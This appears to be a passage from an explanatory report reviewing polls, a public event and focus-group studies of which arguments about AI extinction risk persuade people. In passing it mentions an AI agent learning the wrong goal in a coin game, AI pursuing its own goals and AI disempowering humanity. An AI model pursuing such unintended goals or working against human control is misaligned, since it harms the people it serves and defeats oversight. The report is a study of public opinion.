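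The main poll also included a fake argument as a control, which was introduced as a reason to fear AI but only described how AI might help make music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A high rating in this poll is therefore weak evidence that people understood an argument, let alone that it was sound.

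AI Impacts reported roughly how well the arguments did at raising estimates:

| Result | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Best | People using AI to create a future most others would hate; dangerous technologies in more hands; events moving too fast for people to control |
| Middle | AI as a second species; capable AI with the wrong goals; people handing decisions to superior AI |
| Poor | AI as a black box; large impacts; competition that leaves everyone worse off; the control about music |
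| Worst | Expert opinion |

The 500 people were divided among eleven texts, so only about 45 read each one. At the average rates, nine of them would move up and seven down, so a few people could change an argument's rank. The broad grouping is more believable than the exact order, but even the grouping needs support from other studies.

AI Impacts was surprised that the argument from expert opinion failed, because people constantly use it to justify concern about extinction. A comment below the post suggests that it may have failed because participants believed the experts. The text mentioned experts who gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, but the median participant had already said 11%, so a typical participant who trusted the experts would have had a reason to lower their estimate.

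### An evening at Harvard

People's views shifted much more at the public event at Harvard in March 2026, where the audience was already unusually worried. The two people on stage, Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and the AI safety community, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

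Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which excluded most of the ways governments might prevent a disaster.

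| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The smaller changes among well-read attendees are not surprising, because familiar arguments have less effect than new ones. They don't show that these people found the arguments weak, since everyone started with similar estimates whether or not they knew the arguments. The paper speculates that the experts may have responded to Kestin's suggestion that models trained on human writing have an advantage in learning human values. But only two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance.

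The overall rise was too large to be chance, but the arguments might not account for all of it. People who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Nobody checked whether the change lasted, and there was no comparison group, such as one that heard an equally good speaker argue that AI is safe.

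The contrast with the AI Impacts poll suggests that it matters whether someone answers the counterarguments. At Harvard, Soares could reply to each objection immediately, while the poll's participants read a list of unanswered objections. Another comment on the AI Impacts post proposed adding a response to each counterargument to see whether people's views would shift back. This experiment would be cheap and would test the arguments better than showing only one side.

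### Messages designed to move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The study was done for the Seismic Foundation, which works to mobilize the public on AI risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. The question was which messages would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition.

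Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

Forced choices show which messages people prefer, but not how much any message would move them. Even if all 18 messages were effective, one would still come last. Each theme also had only three messages, and one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers that don't relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't compare them with the simpler explanation that people thought extinction was less likely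 than losing a job.

People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme people find most compelling might therefore not be the one that gets them to call a politician.

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried to make catastrophic risks from AI more convincing. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups in which participants reacted continuously to a script as they heard it. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

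In the August round, Engagious showed participants an account of the Hugging Face break-in instead of the executives. Most had not heard about the break-in, and many were horrified. What had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real, and both conservatives and liberals took the future dangers more seriously.

This fits what the skeptical forecasters said about wanting demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. The incident probably helped, but the test can't separate its effect from the other changes.

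Participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch off AI in a crisis. Like the skeptical forecasters, some participants supported precautions without accepting the most alarming conclusions.

### Which arguments persuade, and what that is worth

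These studies measured different things, from beliefs to preferences among slogans, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking of the arguments. A few patterns appear in more than one study.

The public tends to respond better to warnings about people using AI to cause harm than to warnings about AI with its own goals. Arguments about human misuse of power and about dangerous tools ranked near the top in the AI Impacts poll, and warnings about weapons did better than warnings about existential risk in the Seismic Foundation's test. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed also brought up misuse unprompted. Demonstrations seem to persuade superforecasters, machine-learning researchers and conservative voters more than speculation does.

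Experts are not reliably persuasive messengers. An appeal to expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll, and warnings from executives failed with conservatives. Yet machine-learning researchers preferred material by other machine-learning researchers, and the experts in Field's study liked Russell's excerpt best. An expert giving reasons to colleagues differs greatly from a campaigner telling voters that experts are worried.

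None of this shows which arguments are sound. People found the text about music compelling, though it gave them no reason to fear AI. Messages about jobs would probably do better than messages about extinction even if extinction were more likely, since far more people have known someone who lost a job. When Gates and a colleague published their ratings of readings, one reader was alarmed at the idea of choosing arguments because they convince people, since false arguments could convince people too.

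The reasons people gave are more useful for judging the arguments than the number who agreed, because others can check the reasons against experiments. The objection that developers won't design a goal that causes trouble is too simple, since the game-playing agent that ignored the coin learned the wrong goal even though its reward was designed correctly. The objection that people will notice faults and fix them has more support, because developers have greatly reduced some kinds of misbehavior, but it depends on their finding the faults in time.

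A demonstration can also persuade people of more than it proves. A focus group that hears about the Hugging Face break-in just before a warning about catastrophe may not notice how far the warning goes beyond what the break-in shows.

### Voters who expect extinction and rank it low

In polls, large parts of the public already accept some of the most dramatic conclusions. Kestin and Soares's paper reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's statement calling extinction risk a global priority. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, so a good education and an interest in their future do not guarantee that most people will agree.

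Respondents can agree that something should be a priority without having to rank it against other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll that also made people choose between issues. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. About 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

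Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were barely more likely than other voters to rank it among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, and only about 2% thought extinction likely and did. That means about 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else.

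Many respondents may not have held the belief firmly. The public's estimates of extinction risk also changed greatly when the Forecasting Research Institute used a different question format. Others may believe it but think politicians can do nothing about it, or expect it to happen long after they die. The poll results don't show which explanation is right, because the question was whether extinction was likely, not when it would happen.

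Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. The AI poll closed about a month before the first news of the summer's break-ins, so its figures don't include reactions to them or to the warnings that followed in September.
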